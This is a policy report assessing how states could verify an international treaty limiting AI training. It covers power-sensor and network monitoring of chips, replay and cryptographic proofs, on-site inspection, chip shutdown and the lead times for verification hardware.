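A mechanism can be rated highly before it is ready. Power sensors get a high rating because meters are easy to make, but it is harder to work out from the readings what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart rate the use of power draw to tell training from inference as only Medium.

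Location checks have a similar gap. A signal in an optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip to a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. This is often precise enough to identify the country but not the building, which might suit armed forces that want to hide their chips' exact location from a rival. The timing is straightforward, but it is harder to know that the reply came from the right chip, which depends on a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart think it is unclear whether today's chips protect that key well enough against a physical attack. They rate satellite navigation lower, because its signals are easy to fake and the chips would need antennas.

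Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they can lie.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), FlexHEGs could eventually verify the amount of computing, the training data, the training methods, and even that an operator did not perform certain operations. They would need a secure processor, an enclosure that detects tampering, a way to disable the device, control over the AI chip, a safe update process and private communication between devices. A weakness in any of these could undermine the rest.

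### Three assessments of readiness

Three reports assess the field as a whole, and at first they seem to disagree. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research and development. In a RAND paper, Baker and colleagues also write that many of the technologies in their six layers "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Harack and colleagues, however, find in the Oxford-led report that states could verify many AI agreements today.

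The Oxford finding depends on which agreements one counts:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
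| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that a state sharing knowledge or chips must be willing to risk their misuse. The agreements that states could verify today all involve sharing or pooling something. Agreements to restrain AI development fall under data-centre computing, which the Oxford report says states cannot yet verify. The three reports therefore agree that states cannot yet verify the kind of agreement that matters most for a treaty to limit AI.

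They differ more on what remains to be done, partly because they rate different things. Scher and Thiergart rate mechanisms one at a time, so a sensor can score well even if nobody knows how to interpret its readings. Baker and colleagues judge whole layers, each of which has to work against a state determined to cheat, without leaking secrets. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they list many open problems. For instance, engineers cannot yet confirm on a large scale that a finished chip matches its published design, or tell from the traffic between chips that a cluster did only the work its operator declared.

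Harack and colleagues rate whole agreements and let states combine whatever tools they have. Their scheme for data centres uses simple verification devices on site and a separate, mutually trusted data centre for the sensitive analysis. Their answer is "yes" even though they assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly. But that answer depends on five years of serious effort, which no government has promised.

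The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Aaron Scher worked on the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage worked on the RAND and Oxford reports. The MIRI and RAND judgements also rest on earlier literature and conversations with experts, and all three reports came out before the 2026 tests.

### Telling training from other work on a single chip

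Most of those tests checked whether an outsider can tell if a chip is training a model or just running one. Training should leave a physical trace because it takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text, according to Rahman and Tajdari.

In June, researchers tested nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200, and used them to build a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time.

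Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and rebuilt the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. To simulate a disguise the verifier has never seen, they built the classifier without one family and then tested it on that family.

- When the evader had no inside knowledge of the classifier, average accuracy on unseen disguises was 95.2 per cent.
- When the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.
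- Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case.

These figures hold only if the readings are genuine, and the operator controls the equipment that produces them. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the chips would need a tamper-resistant way to report the readings, and that the verifier would need proof that nobody had replaced the data or the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that such protections do not exist yet.

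A verifier can avoid this problem by using its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

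They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, and tested a classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, but between 48 and 88 per cent for the hardest one. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent.

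The disguises also cut the speed of real training by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. That would matter to a violator with limited hidden capacity, though a state with plenty of chips might accept the slowdown.

### Checking against a record of permitted work

Both classifiers depend on examples of forbidden training, and they performed worst on disguises missing from those examples. Scher and Thiergart had proposed that inspectors instead record what permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips and later investigate anything that looks different. The verifier then does not have to guess how a state might cheat.

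In November, Kimpson tested whether the current a GPU draws can be used to verify its declared work (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU running a model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. A program compared each five-second stretch with recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm when three out of five overlapping stretches didn't match.

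In the main test, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among permitted inference. He excluded four that the recordings cut short. The monitor caught all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In separate recordings with five types of evasion, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training.

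The reference recordings are the weak point. In one trial, Kimpson left recordings of the idle chip out of the reference, and the monitor sounded an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that immediately. With a different gap in the reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working normally. Training during the recording of the reference could cause the same unnoticed failure.

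Inspectors can guard against this by running some training themselves and checking that the monitor flags it. The monitor that missed every episode flagged only 0.17 per cent of openly conducted training, against 100 per cent for the working one, so this check would have exposed it. But Kimpson found other silent failures in which the monitor still flagged open training but missed hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need test cases that closely resemble what a violator might do.

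They would also have to watch the operator make the reference recordings and repeat the process over several days, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

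### How much computing a power meter can rule out

Under an agreement with a compute threshold, verifiers also need to estimate how much hidden computation could have taken place. In October, Kimpson and colleagues worked out what a verifier could conclude from total energy use. Their measure, *β*, is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the meter reading, divided by the most computation the machine could do in the declared number format. A *β* of 0.1 means that hidden computation equal to a tenth of that maximum could have gone undetected.

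The meter leaves this gap because operations do not all use the same amount of energy. A given reading could come from a moderate number of expensive operations or a larger number of cheap ones. If energy were the only constraint, the gap would be:

*β* = *h*(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) / *r*<sub>hidden</sub> + Δ*E* / (*r*<sub>hidden</sub>*C*)

*h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. As far as the verifier can tell, the declared work uses between *r*<sub>low</sub> and *r*<sub>high</sub> units of energy per operation, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and *C* is the machine's capacity. The true limit may be lower, because hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

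Suppose the declared work uses half the machine, that it could use anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 units per operation, and that a hidden operation uses at least 0.8. Ignoring overheads, *β* is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.25. If the verifier re-runs some of the declared work and narrows the range to between 0.95 and 1.05, *β* falls to about 0.06.

Measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips gave the following results:

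| What the verifier has | *β* | Equivalent for 10,000 chips over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The power reading alone, worst case | 1.16 | More than the site's whole declared capacity |
| The power reading alone, against a schedule designed to evade it | At least 0.41 | At least 2.95 million chip-hours |
| The power reading with the tightest extra restrictions, including re-running declared work | 0.059 | About 425,000 chip-hours |

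The worst case exceeds 1 because chips handle some number formats faster than others, and the unit of capacity is based on the declared format. Even the best result would allow about 590 chips to work in secret for the whole month. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work happened, which a power meter cannot confirm.

This is consistent with the high detection rates on the H200. Those tests used how the current varied from moment to moment, which can reveal the kind of work in progress, whereas *β* depends only on total energy. A verifier could use the variation to look for training and combine the total energy with re-runs to limit how much went unexplained.

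### Monitoring a whole data centre

Putting a sensor on every chip would require a lot of equipment inside a rival's servers. A single meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive and might still detect large training runs. The chips in a run alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so their combined power use rises and falls regularly.

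Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data. Their method followed the rhythm even when it drifted, and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of eight ways to hide training worked against it. In its strongest form, this technique concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, hiding training this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

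Fewer than 2 per cent of these runs would escape detection for two days if each day gave the verifier an independent chance, and a frontier run lasts for months. But the days are probably not independent, since a disguise that works one day may well work the next. The method also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, whether or not it is training. The power data came from a model, so a real data centre could behave differently.

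Network taps could provide a second source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that handles all data entering or leaving a cluster. The gateway computes a short code, or hash, from each batch of data and sends only the hash to the verifier. The verifier can later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the operator has changed the data, the hash will no longer match. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

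The verifier would need to check only a random sample of the records. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance, however much traffic there is.

The gateway is still a design. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one ordinary data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that existing equipment performs similar tasks at that speed. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits a second unnoticed, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Preventing that leak depends on making AI outputs exactly reproducible. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, but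 it cannot by itself show that no such work took place inside. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Proving that declared work took place

Both the power bound and the hashes depend on the verifier being able to check the operator's account of its declared work. The usual proposal is to re-run samples of that work. The operator saves its model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings, and the verifier repeats the training between a few of these saves to see whether it produces the next saved version.

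In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a working system of this kind, in which the trainer records quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour and must replay parts of the training on request. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report minimal extra work for the trainer. But their aim is to make published research easier to trust, and a treaty version would also need a data centre that all parties trust to run the replays. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, recognising data and code that an operator has designed to fool a re-run.

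Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private data or the model. The prover produces a short mathematical certificate, which the verifier checks. Unlike confidential computing, this method does not require trust in a chip maker.

The obstacle is the time and memory needed to produce the proofs, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) surveyed and measured in November in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving one step for a 13-billion-parameter model required more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has, and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte chip.

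If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, proving all of a 90-day training run would take about 250 years on the same hardware. Proving a randomly chosen one in every thousand steps would roughly double the total computation, which the parties to a treaty might accept. But the measurements come from fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a fairly small model, so they are weak evidence of how much computation a frontier run would need.

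Proofs of inference may become practical sooner than proofs of training. One system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, although they warn that results from different systems are not directly comparable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates cryptographic proof of training as requiring research and development. Even a proof that took little compute would cover only the work an operator declared. The verifier would need other evidence about what the chips did the rest of the time.

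### From one chip to a rival's data centre

None of these tests monitored a commercial operator's ordinary work, where false alarms might be the first problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, far too many to investigate. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single alarm. A verifier could also look for suspicious patterns across many chips before sending anyone to investigate, but nobody in these studies tried that with current probes.

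Permitted work would also be much more varied. Kimpson's chip ran one small model in three ways, whereas a large operator serves many models under constantly changing demand, and the reference would have to include every kind of work. Some of his results suggest that detectors can do badly on unfamiliar work. He ran his own recordings through two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. Although his recordings came from the same model of chip at the same hosting company as theirs, one classifier flagged all of the permitted prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed a run of hidden training.

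Larger scale helps the verifier in one way, because chips working together leave more evidence. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on machines with up to eight chips, well above their worst results for single chips. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, so it may be harder to hide than the single-chip tests suggest.

However, the researchers played the opponent themselves in these tests. Kimpson's evasion methods did not adapt to his detector, and Gargiulo and Kulp describe their four as initial insights rather than a full evaluation. A state could spend years looking for better methods and keep any it found secret. The high detection rates are encouraging, but they don't show how often a government would be caught.

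The sensors would also need protection from interference, which the probe did not face in the laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that real use would require physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site. That would bring back the political objections that remote monitoring was supposed to reduce.

Even so, between June and November 2026, teams of one to three people took power sensing from a proposal with little adversarial evidence to a series of tests with published data. This suggests that the technology is immature partly because so few people have worked on it. The next stage, a pilot, is harder for small teams to reach on their own because it needs a company or government that will let outsiders attach sensors to working machines. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments by companies and joint projects with government AI security institutes.

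## Physical inspection and shutdown as substitutes for immature technology

Inspectors could enter data centres before any of these devices is ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection, "can often substitute" for missing technology. For example, no AI chip can yet produce a record of its work that a rival state could trust, but an inspector could read the code running on it. This requires no new research, though the operator has to reveal some of its most valuable secrets.

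AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work beside a company's staff, question them, and direct AI agents to search the company's records for violations. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison fits a company supervised by its own government better than it fits a treaty, where that government may be helping to hide the run. If the company supplies the AI agents, the verifier can't be sure that they report everything, and if the verifier supplies them, the company has to let a rival's software read its files.

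### An inspection regime in detail

The fullest plan for such a regime is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models of the time. It would also ban further training of older models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations. New runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they saw no political will for it.

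The regime starts with declarations, in which each state has 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the serial numbers of its chips where available, and the connections between them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, but smuggled chips would be hard to trace this way. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

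States must also gather the registered chips in declared facilities. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters would move their chips into shared buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and to reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, which seems inconsistent with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text.

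Inspectors then count the chips, but they don't have to check every one. Suppose an operator declared 100,000 chips at a site and has secretly removed 1,000 of them. If inspectors look for 300 serial numbers chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing. Cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone is moving chips between counts. Operators must give 14 days' notice of a transfer, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

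Resident inspectors have a well-known precedent at Votkinsk, where thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They were looking for a banned missile, which is too big to hide in a car. A data centre's forbidden product would be a file, so its inspectors would have to work inside the building, where the Americans at Votkinsk could not go. Civilian regulators already work this way, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant.

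Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) find no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously, though they expect centralising the chips to take significant effort (*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and that occasional visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Resident inspectors can provide it, but at 30 per site, as at Votkinsk, a hundred sites would need 3,000 inspectors.

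Interviews and surprise visits are meant to reveal what the register leaves out. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to question many of them. However, the draft lets the employee's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would accuse their government in front of its officials. Scher and Thiergart preferred to hold interviews on neutral ground.

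A more serious flaw in the treaty's rules is that either the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) on its own territory. The host must give access within 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council calls for a visit, but the council must agree unanimously, and those two countries are its only initial members. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, but that would not solve this problem because a veto would be within the rules.

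### Three ways to deal with a working chip

By this point, the inspectors know where the declared chips are and that nobody is moving them, but they don't know what the chips are computing. Without new devices, they have three main options.

- **Read the code.** Inspectors can check what each program does, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to be sure they are seeing the code that is really running.
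- **Restrict the cables.** Operators give each small group of chips an outside connection fast enough only for text, which rules out large training runs. Existing network equipment can do this. The limits might also block permitted work with images and video.
- **Switch the chips off.** If the treaty's technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance, Article VII obliges the operator to cut the power. Inspectors must then keep checking that it stays off.

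The draft's strict limits complicate the cable option. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100s working alone would reach the draft's higher limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 91 days, and could reach the lower limit, for further training of an older model, in nine. Keeping groups to that size would rule out a frontier training run, but not every run that the draft bans. A group of 16 would need two years to reach the higher limit and 73 days to reach the lower one. Inspectors would therefore need very small groups, regular checks of each group's work, or both.

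### Why a halt is easier to verify than a limit

A chip without power cannot compute, so inspectors at a closed site don't have to distinguish one kind of computation from another, and the operator gains nothing by disguising training. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort once the chips are in controlled facilities, because the operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point.

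At a working site, inspectors have to account for almost all of the computing capacity. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Under the same assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.4 per cent of the total. The best result from the power-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues left 5.9 per cent of capacity unexplained. If that figure held here, it would be enough for about fifteen banned runs.

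Verifying even a shutdown requires inspectors on site. Suppose a verifier monitors only the electricity entering a closed data center and cannot account for one megawatt, which might be going to lighting, security and cooling. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so that megawatt could power about 1,400 chips, enough to complete a banned training run in just over eight days. An inspector inside could see whether the machines were running, or put tamper-evident seals on the switches. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

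A halt to chip production is simpler still. Barnett and colleagues consider a moratorium on new AI chips, which they think rival states could easily verify for themselves. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a chip factory has closed. But a moratorium would do nothing about existing chips.

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work. Their draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Once models can do that, inspectors will also have to monitor how people use them, or more chips will have to be switched off.

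### What a shutdown costs

Scher and Thiergart suggest shutdown for emergencies and transitional periods, but not as a permanent arrangement, because AI may be producing great economic value or supporting critical services. Cutting the power to a whole building also stops any ordinary computers inside, so they advise against housing AI and ordinary computers together. A shutdown leaves expensive equipment idle too, and 100,000 H100s would have cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price.

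A shutdown is also easy to reverse. If a government expelled the inspectors and turned a site of 100,000 chips back on, the site could pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in about twelve days, leaving other states little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give those states much longer, since the government would first have to build replacements. Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips but chose to let monitored ones keep running, to preserve the benefits of existing AI and give countries a reason to join.

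### One site under four regimes

The following example uses illustrative percentages to compare the options for a single site with 100,000 chips. Before the treaty, the site spends 70 per cent of its time running text models, 10 per cent running image and video models, and 20 per cent doing training that the treaty bans. Restricted cables rule out the image and video work. The last row assumes that the devices work as intended.

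| Regime | Access the verifier needs | Secrets exposed | Earlier work that can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Inspectors and cameras inside, and control of the power supply | Location, layout and number of chips | None |
| Inspection with restricted cables | The same, plus control of the network equipment and regular checks of each group | The same, plus the network design and some details of the work | 70% |
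| Inspection with code reading | Inspectors inside, with constant access to the code | The same as for shutdown, plus code and possibly models and customers' data | 80% |
| Inspection plus mature devices | Inspectors to guard the sensors, and a trusted data centre to re-run samples | Location, layout, number of chips and patterns of power use | 80% |

In this example, devices allow no more work than code reading, but they expose far less. Compared with a shutdown, they preserve four-fifths of the site's work with a small loss of secrecy. Without devices, an operator that will not show its code must accept the cable limits or close. The owner of a commercial site that mostly serves text models might accept the limits, but the operator of a military site might be unable to accept any of the first three regimes.

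### Whether inspection only moves the barrier

The main reply to the objection is that inspection needs less technology but more political will. Scher and Thiergart largely accept this. In their online abstract, they say access can replace technology "given sufficient political will from the relevant actors". In their report, they also call physical inspection politically difficult because of the access it requires. More access worsens the transparency-security trade-off, so security agencies that might object to a sealed sensor would have stronger reasons to object to a foreign inspector reading code.

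The draft treaty still depends on immature technology at its most sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Article VII allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at these sites and more technical or automated verification, but those methods are not ready. The fallback is to switch the chips off, and few armed forces would agree to that if they relied on AI and doubted that their rival was doing the same.

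Shutdown protects code and models, but governments and companies would have to give up the income and services that the chips provide, and that loss grows as AI becomes more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable monitoring to increase political will, because permitted work could continue.

The reply is strong, but it does not establish that a treaty must wait for technology. Governments frightened enough to close their data centres could verify much of the closure with inspectors, cameras and seals. Governments that are only moderately worried, and want to keep most of their AI industry, would find the inspections too intrusive and the shutdown too expensive, so better verification devices would matter most to them. The American and Chinese governments, which have so far agreed only to talk, are at best in this second group.

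### Agreements that inspectors could verify now

Inspectors and sensors at declared sites would not detect undeclared chips kept elsewhere, which limits what any of these regimes can achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether states could find a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 12 days.

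A higher limit would be easier to verify, because the same hidden cluster would need more than three years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But developers could then legally train much more capable models.

| Agreement | Could inspectors verify it now? |
|---|---|
| Known factories stop making AI chips | Yes, partly from outside |
| Declared data centres switch off their AI chips | Yes, with people on site |
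| Declared data centres do no training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Probably, if operators accept restricted cables or code reading |
| Nobody trains a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | No, because small hidden clusters could do it |
| Operators run existing models only for approved purposes | No, unless the chips are off |
| Military sites that exclude inspectors obey any of these limits | No |

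Bans on research can be partly verified without new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes mechanisms that need no new devices, such as search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape attention.

These answers are more favourable than that of Harack and colleagues, who conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing. This is partly because Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover secret military work. The answer also depends on what counts as success. Inspectors could verify a shutdown of declared sites within months, but most governments would want rules that let their data centres keep working.

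## Lead times: which steps cannot be hurried

Devices that would let data centres keep working under a treaty will take longer to introduce than inspections, and engineering is only part of their lead time.

| Step | What happens | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists find out whether a method works at all | Few researchers, and little hardware to experiment on |
| Design | Engineers turn the method into a device that fits real data centres | Chip makers' secrecy about their products |
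| Adversarial testing | Attackers try to defeat the device, engineers fix it, and the attackers try again | Each round has to wait for the one before |
| Manufacture | Factories make the device or chip in large numbers | Factory time, and another batch if the design has a fault |
| Installation | Technicians fit the devices, or owners replace their chips | The number of sites and of technicians whom both sides trust |
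| Institution-building | An agency writes its procedures and recruits and trains inspectors | Ratification, budgets and pay |
| Mutual acceptance | Each state satisfies itself that the device does its job and nothing else | The security agencies on both sides |

Some of these steps can overlap. For instance, experts from both states could examine a device while engineers are still designing it. If one state develops the device alone, the other's experts have to start examining it with no prior knowledge once it is finished. Other steps depend on a separate decision. Baker and colleagues list designing better security features for AI chips and getting leading chip makers to adopt them as two different challenges.

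### Why more teams help only up to a point

If *S* is the serial work, whose steps must follow one another, *P* is the work that teams can divide among themselves, and *n* is the number of teams, the total time is:

*T* = *S* + *P*/*n*

Suppose a monitoring device needs 18 months of work that must be done in order: 4 months to decide on the design, 8 months to make and correct the hardware, and 6 months to install it in stages. It also needs 120 team-months of work that can be split among teams, such as writing software and testing separate parts.

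| Teams | Divisible work | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 months | 78 months |
| 5 | 24 months | 42 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 40 | 3 months | 21 months |

Going from two teams to five saves three years, while going from 20 to 40 saves three months. The work takes at least 18 months, however many teams there are. The formula also slightly underestimates the time needed, because large projects lose time to coordination.

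AI verification is probably near the top of this table. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side, and called even that optimistic. More money and staff could therefore make the work much faster now. But a government that waited for a crisis and then hired everyone it could find would still have to complete some steps one after another.

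*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a real project, and it divides FlexHEG development into four projects.

| Project | Estimated work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 person-years | Nothing earlier |
| A secure processor that both sides can audit | 12–44 person-years | The enclosure |
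| An accurate record of what the AI chips calculated | About 24 person-years | The processor |
| Software that checks the record against the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones | The record and the processor |

The total is between 40 and 90 person-years, so 50 people could in theory finish in one or two years. But Petrie and Aarne expect deployment to take two to four years, and that assumes the parts fit easily into modern hardware. Teams can start all four projects at the same time by using stand-ins, such as an ordinary programmable network card in place of the secure processor. However, they can't test the complete system against attacks until they have assembled it, and a serious flaw could force them to redesign it.

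### What has to start early, and why

Scher and Thiergart's list of six projects that need work well in advance comes from an appendix to their 2024 report, "Mechanisms Needed Early". It asks which mechanisms governments could introduce quickly if they had the will, and which would take a long time anyway. It gives figures for three kinds of hardware:

- **Secure processors and enclosures added to existing chips or servers:** one to three years.
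- **New AI chips with stronger security:** two to five years, including the time for them to fill most of the world's stock.
- **Inference-only chips:** at least two years to develop and test, probably more, and then further time for mass production.

Inference-only chips might never work as a check on a state. Some of today's inference chips lack operations that training needs, but Scher and Thiergart think a skilled opponent could run the missing operations on other chips or approximate them. The design would also have to withstand training methods that nobody has invented yet, including any that researchers develop to get around it.

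They do not estimate how long it would take to build and equip a mutually trusted data centre. They expect the equipment to be a harder problem than constructing the building, perhaps in a neutral country. Many companies contribute to an AI server, and any of them could have planted a flaw in it. Both sides could examine processors with openly published designs, but these are far slower than leading AI chips. Agreeing on trustworthy equipment might take years of collaboration, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips are not secure.

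Tracking chips requires no new technology, but there is reason to start early because each resale makes records harder to reconstruct. Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to track sales of second-hand H100s throughout 2025 and to require large computing companies to report where their AI data centres are. Governments could also offer universities and small firms tax incentives to keep their chips in large data centres, or cheap shared computing so that they don't need their own chips. The same reasoning applies to the supply chain, since a treaty is of little use if a state can make AI chips in secret. Scher and Thiergart also considered stricter export controls, but warned that these might speed up China's own chip production and reduce American influence.

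Securing model weights before anyone steals them may be the only chance to monitor their use. A verifier who wants to monitor inference has to know about every copy of a model. Inspectors can watch the weights while they stay in a few data centres, but after a theft, copies could be running anywhere. Scher and Thiergart warn that security against the most capable states could take many years, and a rival would need some way to confirm that it works.

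Companies have begun some of this work for their own reasons. In an October 2026 update on its security research, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, and had studied which systems would take longest to change before it could operate cut off from outside networks. The prototype took about five months from when Anthropic set the goal in May, but converting a whole company is a much larger job.

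Scher and Thiergart's figures are expert judgements from late 2024, and nobody has tested them by completing one of these projects.

### Newer estimates

Petrie and Aarne are more pessimistic about new chips. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the features to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturers start. The design part is a rough guess, because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules.

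In their July 2025 report, Harack and colleagues agree that a new on-chip mechanism would need several years to reach a meaningful share of AI compute. They think engineers might design, build and deploy off-chip devices much sooner, with "as little as several months of focused efforts".

| Mechanism | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Off-chip devices | Several months at best | Harack and colleagues |
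| Tamper-evident enclosures | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Secure processors added to existing hardware | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEGs by retrofit or firmware update, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| New chips with stronger security, including replacement of the stock | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with built-in FlexHEGs, including replacement of the stock | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
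| Inference-only chips, before mass production | At least 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |

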